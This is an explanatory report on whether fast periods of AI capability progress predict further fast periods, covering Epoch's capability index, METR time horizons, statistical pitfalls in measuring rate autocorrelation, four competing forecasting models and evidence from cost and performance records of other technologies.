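# Whether Fast AI Progress Predicts More Fast Progress: Rates Over Time Within Developers and Technique Families

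## What a rate of progress is, and what it means for rates to be correlated

AI systems improve at an uneven pace. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may make large gains one year and small ones the next, and a training technique may improve results quickly for a while before another replaces it. Forecasters usually start from the pace they have seen so far, so they need to know whether a fast period makes another fast period more likely. The answer affects both the central estimate of a long-term forecast and the width of its uncertainty range.

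A *level* is how capable a system is at a given date, on a stated scale. A *rate* is the change in level divided by the time the change took. The *frontier* is the best level that any developer has reached so far, or that a single developer has reached where the text says so. It therefore rises in steps and never falls, and its rate over three months may be zero simply because nobody released a record-setting model in that time.

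Everything then hangs on the scale, and a poor one can produce a slowdown or a surge out of nothing.

### The same gains on different scales

If five models released six months apart score 2, 10, 50, 90 and 98 per cent on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, the gains in percentage points are 8, 40, 40 and 8. Progress seems to speed up sharply and then slow down. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, the same gains are 1.7, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.7. The largest gain is five times the smallest in percentage points, but only 1.3 times the smallest in log-odds.

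The percentages are misleading because a test separates models well only in the middle of its range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, points out that a very bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero. The same problem occurs at 100 per cent. Models pass through that middle range quickly, so no single test can measure their progress for long.

Epoch AI's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score from 41 benchmarks that Epoch AI combines. It uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

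expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 per cent on it. Rearranging the equation gives log-odds = a(C − D), so on any one benchmark, equal changes in log-odds correspond to equal changes in capability. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, and its difficulty then helps to place models that were not tested on the first.

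The rate of progress measured on a benchmark depends as much on its slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability, as on its difficulty. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, at an equal difficulty of 145.4. A model that moves from ECI 140 to ECI 150 should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. For the same improvement, someone who followed only ARC-AGI would report more than twice the rate of progress of someone who followed only WeirdML.

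The units of the index are a convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, notes that the equation fits equally well if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, so "10 points a year" means half that distance a year. Epoch AI calls absolute slopes on the index meaningless for this reason, but a change from 8 points a year to 16 is a doubling of pace whatever the units.

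The other scale has a unit that is easier to picture. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. They took 170 tasks, mostly in software, that occupy a skilled person for anything from a second or so to around 30 hours. They recorded how long people needed for most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and ran AI models on the same set. For each model they fitted a curve, which can take the form

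probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, b governs how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the model has an even chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

Requiring a higher success rate makes a model's time horizon much shorter but barely changes the rate at which horizons grow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent success and about 15 minutes at 80 per cent, but Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 212 days at 50 per cent and every 213 days at 80 per cent.

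Forecasters measure horizons on a logarithmic scale, where the rate of progress is the number of doublings per year. Suppose a horizon grows from one hour to two, four and then eight hours at yearly intervals. The yearly gains in hours are 1, 2 and 4, so each fast year seems to bring a faster one, but the rate is constant at one doubling per year. Measuring progress in hours would make fast progress seem to persist in every exponential series, whether or not an unusually fast year had any bearing on the next.

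The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models. They checked the line on the rest and reported an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When the index launched, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Even so, equal steps on either scale may not be equal gains in capability. The even spacing of the ECI comes from the assumed S-shaped curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. For time horizons, there is direct evidence of uneven spacing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty grows with the time a task takes humans.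 Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A developer whose models crossed that range in a given year would show a fast rate that year and then a slowdown, even if the underlying pace hadn't changed.

In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use. METR has since added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

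Published levels also change after publication. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift the score of a model whose own results have not changed. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, which changed some horizons. Both levels used to calculate a rate should come from the same edition of the data, so that a revision is not counted as progress.

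### Correlation between successive rates

Levels are of little use for the question of persistence. In any steadily rising series a high level follows a high level, whatever the rates are doing. What matters is whether a rate above the average tends to come before another rate above the average, and the usual measure is the autocorrelation of the rates: the correlation between each period's rate and the next one's. For n rates r₁ to rₙ of equal length, with mean m,

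autocorrelation = [(r₁ − m)(r₂ − m) + (r₂ − m)(r₃ − m) + … + (rₙ₋₁ − m)(rₙ − m)] / [(r₁ − m)² + (r₂ − m)² + … + (rₙ − m)²]

A positive correlation means that fast periods tend to follow fast ones, a negative correlation means that fast and slow periods tend to alternate, and zero means that there is neither tendency.

In an invented example, a developer starts at ECI 100 and gains 4, 6, 10 and 12 points in four successive years. The mean gain is 8, the deviations are −4, −2, 2 and 4, and the autocorrelation is (8 − 4 + 8)/40, or 0.3. A second developer starts at the same score and makes the same gains in the order 4, 12, 6, 10, which gives an autocorrelation of −0.7. Both developers end at 132 with the same average rate, so the average cannot distinguish them.

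Four rates are far too few to estimate an autocorrelation reliably, and the series in this field are not much longer. For unrelated rates, the standard error is roughly 1/√n, or about 0.35 for eight half-yearly rates. The estimate is also biased downward. Deviations from a series' own mean must sum to zero, so one high value forces the others to be low on average. Unrelated rates will therefore show an average autocorrelation of −1/n, which is −0.25 for four rates, so a mildly negative estimate from a short series is to be expected even when the rates are unrelated.

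### Whose rate persists

"Does fast progress continue?" combines questions that can have different answers. One is whether the frontier of the whole field will rise unusually fast next year if it rose unusually fast last year.

Another concerns a developer's standing against its rivals. A developer's rate can be split into the field's rate plus the developer's own margin. If the field speeds up from 10 ECI points a year to 20 while one developer goes from 15 to 20, that developer is progressing faster than before, but its margin has fallen from 5 points a year to zero. Persistence in its raw rate would mostly reflect the field, so a test of whether developers that outpace the field keep doing so has to use the margins.

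A developer that concentrates on code could also gain or lose margin on the index if the mix of tests changes. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

A technique family is a group of systems that share the main method behind their gains, such as scaled pretraining (larger models trained on more data) or reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Every family could slow down as it ages while the field keeps its pace, if a new family arrives in time. Data from Ho and colleagues show something like this handover, since all the models that advanced the frontier between a cutoff in October 2024 and late 2025 were reasoning models. Steady progress at the frontier is therefore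 not evidence that any one method is improving steadily.

### Four sources of misleading correlation

Even with the right scale and the right question, measured rates can be correlated when there is no persistence, or uncorrelated when there is some. The worked examples below illustrate the size of each effect.

**Windows that share data.** Suppose a forecaster computes the gain over the past four quarters every quarter. Successive figures share three quarters, so the correlation between one figure and the next is 3/4 even if the quarterly gains are entirely unrelated. Fitting a straight line through the five levels in each window raises the correlation to 0.81, because the line gives more weight to the gains in the middle. A chart of "the trend over the last year" will therefore always look smooth and persistent, and testing whether progress really is persistent requires windows that do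 not overlap.

A single change in a developer's average rate can make its yearly rates correlated. Suppose a developer averages 8 points a year for a long stretch and then 16 for another of equal length, and each year's figure varies independently around the average with a standard deviation of 4. Within either stretch, the correlation between one year's rate and the next is zero. Across both it is about 0.5, because most of the early years fall below the overall mean of 12 and most of the later ones above it. The change in the average lasted, but it happened only once, so it is weak evidence that an unusually good year tends to bring another.

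Ho and colleagues place a break in the frontier trend at April 2024, with nearly double the slope afterwards. METR, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that Anthropic's scores on its in-house version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Splitting a series at such a break removes the false correlation it creates, if the break is real. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average.

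**Developers whose averages differ.** The same arithmetic applies across companies. Suppose one developer averages 10 points a year and another averages 20, and each varies independently from year to year around its own average with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between one year's rate and the next, pooled across both developers, is again about 0.5. It reflects the fact that one company is faster, and doesn't show that a company's latest good year predicts its next. Subtracting each developer's own average fixes this, but it also reintroduces the downward bias of −1/n for each developer, because the average is calculated from the same few rates.

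**Noise in the levels.** This one pushes the other way. Suppose true capability rises along a straight line at a constant g per period, and each measured level Lₜ contains an independent error eₜ with variance s². The measured rates for two successive periods are

rₜ = Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁ = g + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

rₜ₊₁ = Lₜ₊₁ − Lₜ = g + eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

The error eₜ is added to the first rate and subtracted from the second. If a model scores 4 points too high, the gain leading up to it is 4 points too large and the gain after it is 4 points too small. The two rates share only this error, so their covariance is −s². Each rate contains two errors, so its variance is 2s². For a developer whose true progress never varied, the correlation is therefore −s²/(2s²), or −0.5.

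Real series contain both noise and real variation. If the true rates have variance v and correlation c, the measured correlation is (cv − s²)/(v + 2s²). When v = 2s², half the variance in the measured rates is noise. A true correlation of 0.5 would then be measured as zero, and a forecaster who took that at face value would miss a real pattern.

How much this matters depends on whether the errors are independent, and for time horizons a good part of the error is shared between models. Kwa and colleagues note that a sample of unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together, so they trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by including the uncertainty in human completion times throughout the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10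 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels when one log horizon is subtracted from another, leaving only the errors specific to each model, which push the correlation towards −0.5.

Measurement errors at the frontier also tend to be upward. Luck helps set records, so a record-holder is more likely than an ordinary model to have a result that overstates its ability, and its successor has to beat that inflated result.

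Spacing the measurements further apart reduces the error in each rate. If each ECI score has an independent error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 2.8 points. The resulting error in the rate is about 5.7 points a year if the scores are six months apart, and 2.8 if they are a year apart. But longer periods yield fewer rates. Four years of data give eight half-yearly rates or four yearly ones, and with only four, the bias from the short series alone is −0.25.

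## Four views of what a fast period predicts

Suppose a developer has gained about 7.5 ECI points every half-year for several years. In the latest half-year it gains 12.5, which puts it 5 points above its earlier straight-line trend. A forecaster could reasonably expect anything from 2.5 to 15 points in the next half-year, depending on where gains come from.

That spread comes from four views. Under *return to trend*, the trend line determines progress, and the developer falls back to it. Under *lasting jumps*, the developer keeps its extra 5 points and continues at its usual pace. Under *exhaustion*, the developer has used up part of a limited stock of gains and will now slow down. Under *self-reinforcement*, the developer's better systems help it build the next ones faster.

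The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that people who fear advanced AI should not speed it up. Commenters disagreed about, among other things, whether early progress adds to the total or only brings later progress forward. In one comment, Richard Korzekwa, director at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology to help forecast AI, sketched models of return to trend, lasting jumps and exhaustion.

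### Return to trend

The simplest model is a straight line plus a temporary deviation:

Lₜ = a + μt + eₜ

Lₜ is the level in period t, a is the starting level, μ is the normal gain per period, and eₜ is a random deviation unrelated to the previous one. A jump above the trend line only brings forward gains that were coming anyway. A developer that is 5 points above the line this half-year is expected to be back on it next half-year, so its expected gain is 7.5 − 5, or 2.5 points, and then 7.5 points per half-year after that.

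In Korzekwa's version, the quality of the AI that exists at any time is a draw from a normal distribution whose centre grows exponentially. A surprising system affects what you should expect of AI some years later only if it changes your estimate of the centre, its growth rate or the spread.

The best argument for a guiding line is that progress has several inputs, and a clever idea speeds up only some of them. Another commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* listed investment, computing hardware, people learning the field and companies building products. All of these take time, even when people hurry in response to an impressive model. The commenter found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. If someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010, the field might have reached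 its early-2023 level in about 2018. The ten-year lead would have shrunk to five years because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and moved on to bigger training runs.

Delays should shrink in the same way. Conjecture's essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He argued that holding the technique back would slow progress for a while and then lead to faster, more abrupt change once people realised they had underestimated the models.

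At least one input to AI progress has grown fairly steadily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. It also warns that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed, probably because reasoning models arrived.

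The developer may also return only partway to trend. If it keeps half of its 5-point lead, its next gain is 5 points, midway between the return-to-trend and lasting-jump forecasts.

Under return to trend, a developer's expected next gain depends on where its level stands relative to the trend line, however fast it got there. A developer that starts 5 points below the line and gains 12.5 ends on it, so its expected next gain is an ordinary 7.5. Rates alone don't distinguish this developer from the one that jumped above the line. Across many periods with independent deviations from the line, the correlation between successive rates is −0.5. Pure measurement error produces the same correlation, so a developer that seems to fall back to its trend may just have had a lucky test result.

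### Lasting jumps

Here each level builds on the previous level, and no line pulls it back:

Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The term nₜ is a new random amount each period. The developer keeps its extra 5 points permanently, and its expected next gain is 7.5. This model is a random walk with drift. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) fitted it to the costs of 53 technologies.

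Korzekwa described a process in which each day has a small chance of an advance, and the size of an advance does not depend on earlier ones. A large advance today brings any given milestone closer because less remains to be done, but it does not change how quickly later advances arrive.

The comments on Conjecture's essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* contain a good argument for this view. Conjecture had drawn a graph in which a slight increase in progress now made dangerous AI arrive much earlier. Korzekwa replied that the increase wasn't slight, because the raised curve looked about twice as high as the original by the time it reached the danger point. If the increase brought the date forward from 15 years away to 10, it equaled five years of progress. Another commenter wrote that "exponentials are memoryless." If you push an exponential forward by a year, every later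 milestone comes exactly one year earlier.

Technological progress can come in short bursts. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records from the electronics industry to trace the best available value of measures such as memory clock speed. They counted a rise of more than about 26 per cent between successive observations as a substantial advance. For the 29 measures they studied in detail, 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79 per cent of the total gain on average, compared with a third if progress had been perfectly even. Some of this concentration comes from how the windows were chosen, since each starts with a large gain.

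The size of the first gain was not significantly correlated with the share of progress that came in the following two years (rank correlation −0.15, p = 0.20). This gives return to trend little support, but the share is a crude measure because a bigger first gain lowers it even when later gains continue as before. M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at whether the chance of an advance depended on the time since the previous one. The apparent relationship disappeared when they allowed the overall rate to vary slowly, as lasting jumps would predict.

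Even someone who accepts lasting jumps should raise the forecast a little after a fast period, because nobody knows the developer's normal pace, μ, exactly. If the developer averaged 7.5 points over eight earlier half-years, the new gain of 12.5 points raises its average to 8.1. The fast half-year is evidence about that pace, even though it doesn't cause the next half-year's gain.

Keeping a jump in level is different from keeping a higher rate. A developer might also have hired well or found a method that is still paying off. A variant of the model allows for this:

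rₜ₊₁ = μ + c(rₜ − μ) + nₜ₊₁

Here r is the gain in a period and c is the share of the surplus rate that persists. When c is zero, this variant is the same as the plain model of lasting jumps. When c is one half, the surplus of 5 points falls to 2.5 in the next period, and the expected gain is 10. The surplus keeps halving, so the developer eventually settles 10 points above its old line. This variant is closest to what people usually mean by momentum.

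### Exhaustion

Korzekwa thought another model was more realistic, in which advances come from a limited pool and each can be discovered only once. The chance of finding one may then depend on how many are left.

A technique might have ten improvements left to find, each worth 2.5 points and each with an even chance of discovery in any half-year. On average, the developer would find half of them in the first half-year, for 12.5 points, and half of the remainder in the second, for 6.25. The more it finds in the first, the less it can expect to gain in the second. If it finds seven, three remain and the next expected gain is 3.75 points. If it finds three, seven remain and the next expected gain is 8.75.

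The general form is

rₜ₊₁ = f × Sₜ

where Sₜ is the stock left after period t and f is the fraction that the developer uses each period. Conjecture's essay, too, describes progress as often following an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exploited the current direction. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the idea to AI by treating base models and reasoning as two technologies that each level off.

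A technique can also become too expensive to scale up further, even though it still works. Suppose a new training method takes up 1 per cent of a developer's budget. Using ten times as much of it adds 9 per cent to total costs. The next tenfold increase adds 83 per cent, and the one after that makes total costs five and a half times as large. If every tenfold increase brings the same improvement, progress will be fast while the method is cheap and slow once it takes up most of the budget.

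Forecasters rarely know the size of the stock, so a gain of 12.5 points could be half of a 25-point stock or a quarter of a 50-point one. In the second case, using another quarter of what remains gives 9.4 points next time. A fast start is therefore also evidence that the technique has a large stock. Techniques that start fast may produce the largest later gains, even if they all slow down.

### Self-reinforcement

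If each period's gain is larger than the last by a constant proportion g, then

rₜ₊₁ = (1 + g)rₜ

With g at one fifth, a gain of 12.5 points leads to one of 15, then 18, then 21.6.

The most direct way fast progress could lead to more is for AI systems to do some of the research. Ho and colleagues mention this as a way that progress on algorithms, and therefore on capabilities, could accelerate. Investment can have a similar effect. A defender of Conjecture's essay pointed to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The technique made models more impressive and more useful to customers, which attracted investment sooner, and the defender expected the effects of that investment to compound.

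Self-reinforcing progress requires more than compounding. As one of the essay's critics pointed out, capability that grows in proportion to itself, dC/dt = kC, still doubles at a constant rate. For progress to reinforce itself, k must also rise, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took a sixth less time than the last (10 months, then 8.3, then 6.9), infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so the pattern would have to break down before then.

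Research also gets harder as it advances. If every extra ECI point makes researchers 3 per cent more productive but makes the next point 4 per cent harder to gain, progress slows despite the help from AI. If the productivity gain is 5 per cent instead, progress speeds up. The view therefore requires AI's help to grow faster than the difficulty, and evidence that AI is useful in research is not enough to show this.

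### The unpublished check at AI Impacts

In his comment, Korzekwa also described an attempt to find out whether return to trend or lasting jumps is closer to reality. Using data on advances in AI and other technologies, he and his colleagues compared the size of each advance, as a fraction of the level at the time, with the time since the trend began and the time since the previous advance.

In the return-to-trend view, the trend line keeps rising even when a technology does not improve, so an advance after a long wait should be larger, and gains after a large advance should be smaller for a while. In the lasting-jumps view, neither should happen.

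Korzekwa concluded that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later fractional rate of progress, which favours lasting jumps. But just before this, he wrote that the group did not find evidence that the size of an advance was *independent* of those times, which, taken literally, points away from his conclusion. The passage makes sense only if he meant that they found no evidence of *dependence*. Even then, failing to find a relationship in a small dataset is weak evidence that none exists.

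Korzekwa called the work "super preliminary". The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had done any remotely rigorous statistics. The group chose the two models because many people seemed to hold them implicitly and because they looked easy to check. The trends were mostly exponential, so a technology near the bend of an S-curve might behave differently. The group did not test exhaustion because it was trying to model progress that was not slowing down. Korzekwa's best guess was still that faster AI progress now leads to slower progress later, but he offered the check as a reason to be cautious about that guess.

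### How soon the forecasts separate

The table covers the two years after the developer's 12.5-point gain. Under the exhaustion view, all further gains are assumed to come from the one 25-point technique.

| View | First half-year | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Return to trend | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Lasting jumps | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Lasting jumps, half of surplus rate persists | 10 | 8.75 | 8.13 | 7.81 | 34.7 |
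| Exhaustion | 6.25 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 11.7 |
| Self-reinforcement | 15 | 18 | 21.6 | 25.9 | 80.5 |

The four views can give very different dates. For example, a milestone 60 points above the developer's level before the fast half-year is four years away at the normal pace. Under return to trend, that date doesn't change. Lasting jumps bring it forward by four months, or by about eight if half of the surplus rate persists. Under self-reinforcement, the developer reaches the milestone in about 22 months. Under exhaustion, the developer never gets there unless it finds another technique.

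One more half-year of data can separate only the most extreme forecasts. Suppose actual gains scatter around each forecast with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a forecaster choosing between two views picks the one whose forecast was closer. The forecaster will choose wrongly about 11 per cent of the time between return to trend and self-reinforcement, 23 per cent between lasting jumps and self-reinforcement, 31 per cent between return to trend and lasting jumps, and 45 per cent between lasting jumps and exhaustion, where guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.

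Observing more half-years makes some of these views easier to tell apart. The error in distinguishing lasting jumps from self-reinforcement falls to about 10 per cent with two half-years, and the error in distinguishing lasting jumps from exhaustion falls to about 16 per cent with four.

Waiting longer doesn't help distinguish return to trend from lasting jumps, because both predict 7.5 points in every half-year after the first. A forecaster needs either more jumps to study or a record of forecast errors over different lengths of time. If jumps last, errors accumulate, so a typical error of 5 points after one half-year grows to 10 after four and 20 after sixteen. If levels return to trend, the typical error stays at about 5 points no matter how far ahead the forecast looks.

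Establishing that surplus rates persist is just as hard. If the rates are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is roughly 1/√n, so a correlation of 0.5 is two standard errors from zero only with at least sixteen half-yearly rates, or eight years of data.

A positive correlation can also mislead. The autocorrelation is about 0.19 for the gains 12.5, 6.25, 3.13 and 1.56, and about 0.25 for the gains 12.5, 15, 18 and 21.6. Both are positive because neighbouring gains resemble each other, even though progress is collapsing in the first series and accelerating in the second. Forecasters therefore have to look at the gains in order as well as at the coefficient.

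### Where the views part

Whether a developer keeps a jump probably depends on what caused it. The commenter who expected a year's lead to shrink to half a year thought that missing an obvious idea with a short lead time delays progress only briefly, because someone soon finds it. By the same logic, finding such an idea early gives only a brief advantage. Someone replying from Conjecture's side disputed the underlying assumption that the field was bound to end up roughly where it did, arguing that GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scaling and that AI might have taken a very different path without them. If progress depends that much on particular events, it may have no fixed trend to return to.

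A jump may also last for the field even if the developer that made it loses its lead. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the whole group was only four or five months of progress apart. The 5-point surplus in the example is worth four months at the developer's normal pace, and a lead of that size could disappear quickly as rivals caught up. In that case, jumps would last at the frontier, while each developer's margin over the others would return to trend.

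If each technique stops producing gains after 25 points, a developer needs a new one every 20 months on average to keep gaining 7.5 points per half-year. People who agree that every technique runs out can still disagree about how often new ones will arrive, and the long-term forecast depends on that rate.

The dispute over self-reinforcement is about how strong the feedback is. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, examines an earlier model of when AI could speed up algorithmic progress on its own. That model used reported gains from using AI to estimate a total effect of about 0.09 per ECI point, which was too weak for progress to sustain itself. It left out research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running. Better taste produces more progress from the same experimental computing power. *TasteVal* includes this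 effect and finds that progress becomes self-sustaining if the return to researcher quality exceeds about 0.21.

This result assumes that taste improves as quickly in real frontier research as it does on the test. Among the most recent models tested, the benefit from better choices doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. At that rate, if the frontier gains 15 points a year, each unit of experimental compute would be almost ten times as effective after one year. That is a lot to infer from a test, so METR's study of acceleration inside Anthropic is a more direct way to find out whether anything like it is happening.

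## What the records of other technologies, firms and countries show

A few years of half-yearly rates are not enough to distinguish between the four views. Other fields have more data over longer periods, such as yearly costs for dozens of technologies, thousands of broken video game records, and growth figures for over a hundred countries. In most of these, an unusually fast period only weakly predicts the rate in the next period.

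### The costs of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk with drift, the model in which jumps last, on the historical costs of technologies. They began with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and polystyrene, and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Most of the remaining 53 were chemicals, and many series had only 15 or 20 yearly values.

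For each technology, they went back to every possible past year, took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years, and projected it forward. This produced 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. If the yearly changes are unrelated, the errors should follow

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past changes behind it. The first term comes from random changes that accumulate after the forecast date. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that gets bigger with every year of projection. With five past changes, the two terms are equal at five years, where the typical error is 3.2K. At 20 years it is 10K, and the misjudged trend accounts for four fifths of the variance. Using 16 past changes cuts the 20-year error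 to 6.7K.

The actual forecast errors grew roughly as the formula predicted as forecasts looked further ahead. The random walk was also more accurate on average than a fixed trend line, especially for short-range forecasts, which suggests that jumps tend to last rather than fade back to the trend.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell steadily as they lengthened the window of past data from 4 years to 16, so a technology's long-run average was a better guide than its recent pace. This suggests that technologies don't often switch to a new pace and keep it, because older data would then have made the forecasts worse.

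However, the squared errors were about twice as large as unrelated yearly changes would produce. To explain this, they let some of each year's random change carry over into the next:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average change, vₜ is the new random amount in year t, with variance σ², and θ is the share that carries over. The next year's change is μ + vₜ₊₁ + θvₜ, so the two changes have only vₜ in common. Their covariance is θσ², and each has a variance of (1 + θ²)σ², which gives

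correlation between successive changes = θ/(1 + θ²)

In this model, changes two years apart share no random term, so their correlation is zero. Momentum therefore lasts only one year, and the correlation between changes in consecutive years cannot exceed 0.5.

A θ of 0.63, equivalent to a correlation of 0.45, best matched the size of the forecast errors. A weighted average of the estimates for individual technologies gave a θ of 0.25, equivalent to a correlation of 0.24. Suppose a technology's cost normally falls by 10 per cent a year but fell by 20 per cent this year. The expected fall next year is roughly 14.5 per cent on the higher estimate and 12.4 per cent on the lower one. The year after, the expected fall returns to 10 per cent on both estimates.

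Even this may overstate the momentum. Many of the yearly costs are averages over the year, and Farmer and Lafond point out that averaging can create correlation where there was none. If a cost follows a random walk from day to day, successive changes in its yearly averages have a correlation of about 0.25, which is almost exactly the lower estimate. Farmer and Lafond chose the higher estimate to match the size of the errors, so it also reflects anything else that makes errors larger, such as an occasional lasting change in a technology's trend.

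The correlation was of little use for predicting the next change. When Farmer and Lafond used it to adjust their predictions, the errors fell by only a few per cent, even for forecasts one year ahead.

The correlation matters much more for the uncertainty range, because random changes that reinforce each other move costs further from the trend. Although solar panels had become about 10 per cent cheaper each year for three decades, Farmer and Lafond's model with the higher θ still gave a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correlation, the same formula gives about a 1 per cent chance.

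Technologies that improved faster on average were also more erratic. On the fitted line, K is about 0.1 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.1 a year, and 0.4 for one whose log cost falls by 0.5. Swings nearly as large as the trend are therefore normal, so in a fast-moving field like AI, one very good year is weak evidence that the trend has changed. Over horizons longer than 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast. That could be a sign of exhaustion, but few of the series are long enough to test it.

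Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving and left out the others. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to leave out, so this selection makes continued progress look a little more likely than it was.

### Why some technologies are always faster

Christopher Magee and his colleagues study performance as well as cost. They plotted 73 measures of performance in 28 fields of technology, such as electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). The curves were roughly exponential, so each technology improved by a fairly steady percentage a year over the long run, but that percentage varied widely between fields.

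These differences are probably not luck, because features of a field's patents strongly predict how fast it improves. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes a study in which Benson and Magee compared improvement rates with how recent a field's patents were and how often later patents cited them, and found a strong correlation (R² = 0.76). Triulzi and Magee later found that the best predictors were how central a field's cited patents were in the whole network of US patents and how quickly its number of highly cited patents grew.

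Each technology seems to have a characteristic pace that lasts, so knowing it helps a forecaster. But a steady exponential over decades doesn't show whether a year above that pace makes another more likely. Pooling data on transistors and milk production would create a false correlation between one year's progress and the next because their average rates differ, just as pooling a fast developer with a slow one does.

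### Steps and pauses

A smooth exponential can also hide long pauses and sudden jumps. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) recorded the best commercial product each year for 26 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. Performance often stayed flat for years and then jumped. The paper's model, Step And Wait, therefore forecasts how long the next pause will last and how big the next step will be. Each technology has its own typical step and pause, but a single technology has few of either, so the model moves both estimates towards those of the other technologies.

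The typical pauses were very different. For incandescent bulbs, the model's average wait was almost 20 years. For fibre optics it was under two.

Sood and colleagues tested the Step And Wait model on 25 of the technologies by hiding the last five years of data. Its median error was 0.20 on their logarithmic scale, compared with 0.45 for an exponential curve, the form of Moore's law. Among the models they tried without extra information, only Step And Wait did better than assuming no change, which had an error of 0.24. Adding facts such as the number of competing technologies cut Step And Wait's error to 0.13, but its error as a percentage of performance rose from 5 to 7.

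This seems to contradict Farmer and Lafond, who found trends useful for forecasting. The choice of technologies explains at least part of the difference. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that were clearly getting cheaper, while Sood and colleagues included mature products that might go five years without improving. For those products, an exponential trend predicts gains that don't happen.

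Sood and colleagues also used the model to test for return to trend, under which a large step should lead to a longer wait. They found no significant relationship between the size of a step and the wait after it. Korzekwa had reached a similar conclusion after his group at AI Impacts looked for the same kind of effect in much rougher data.

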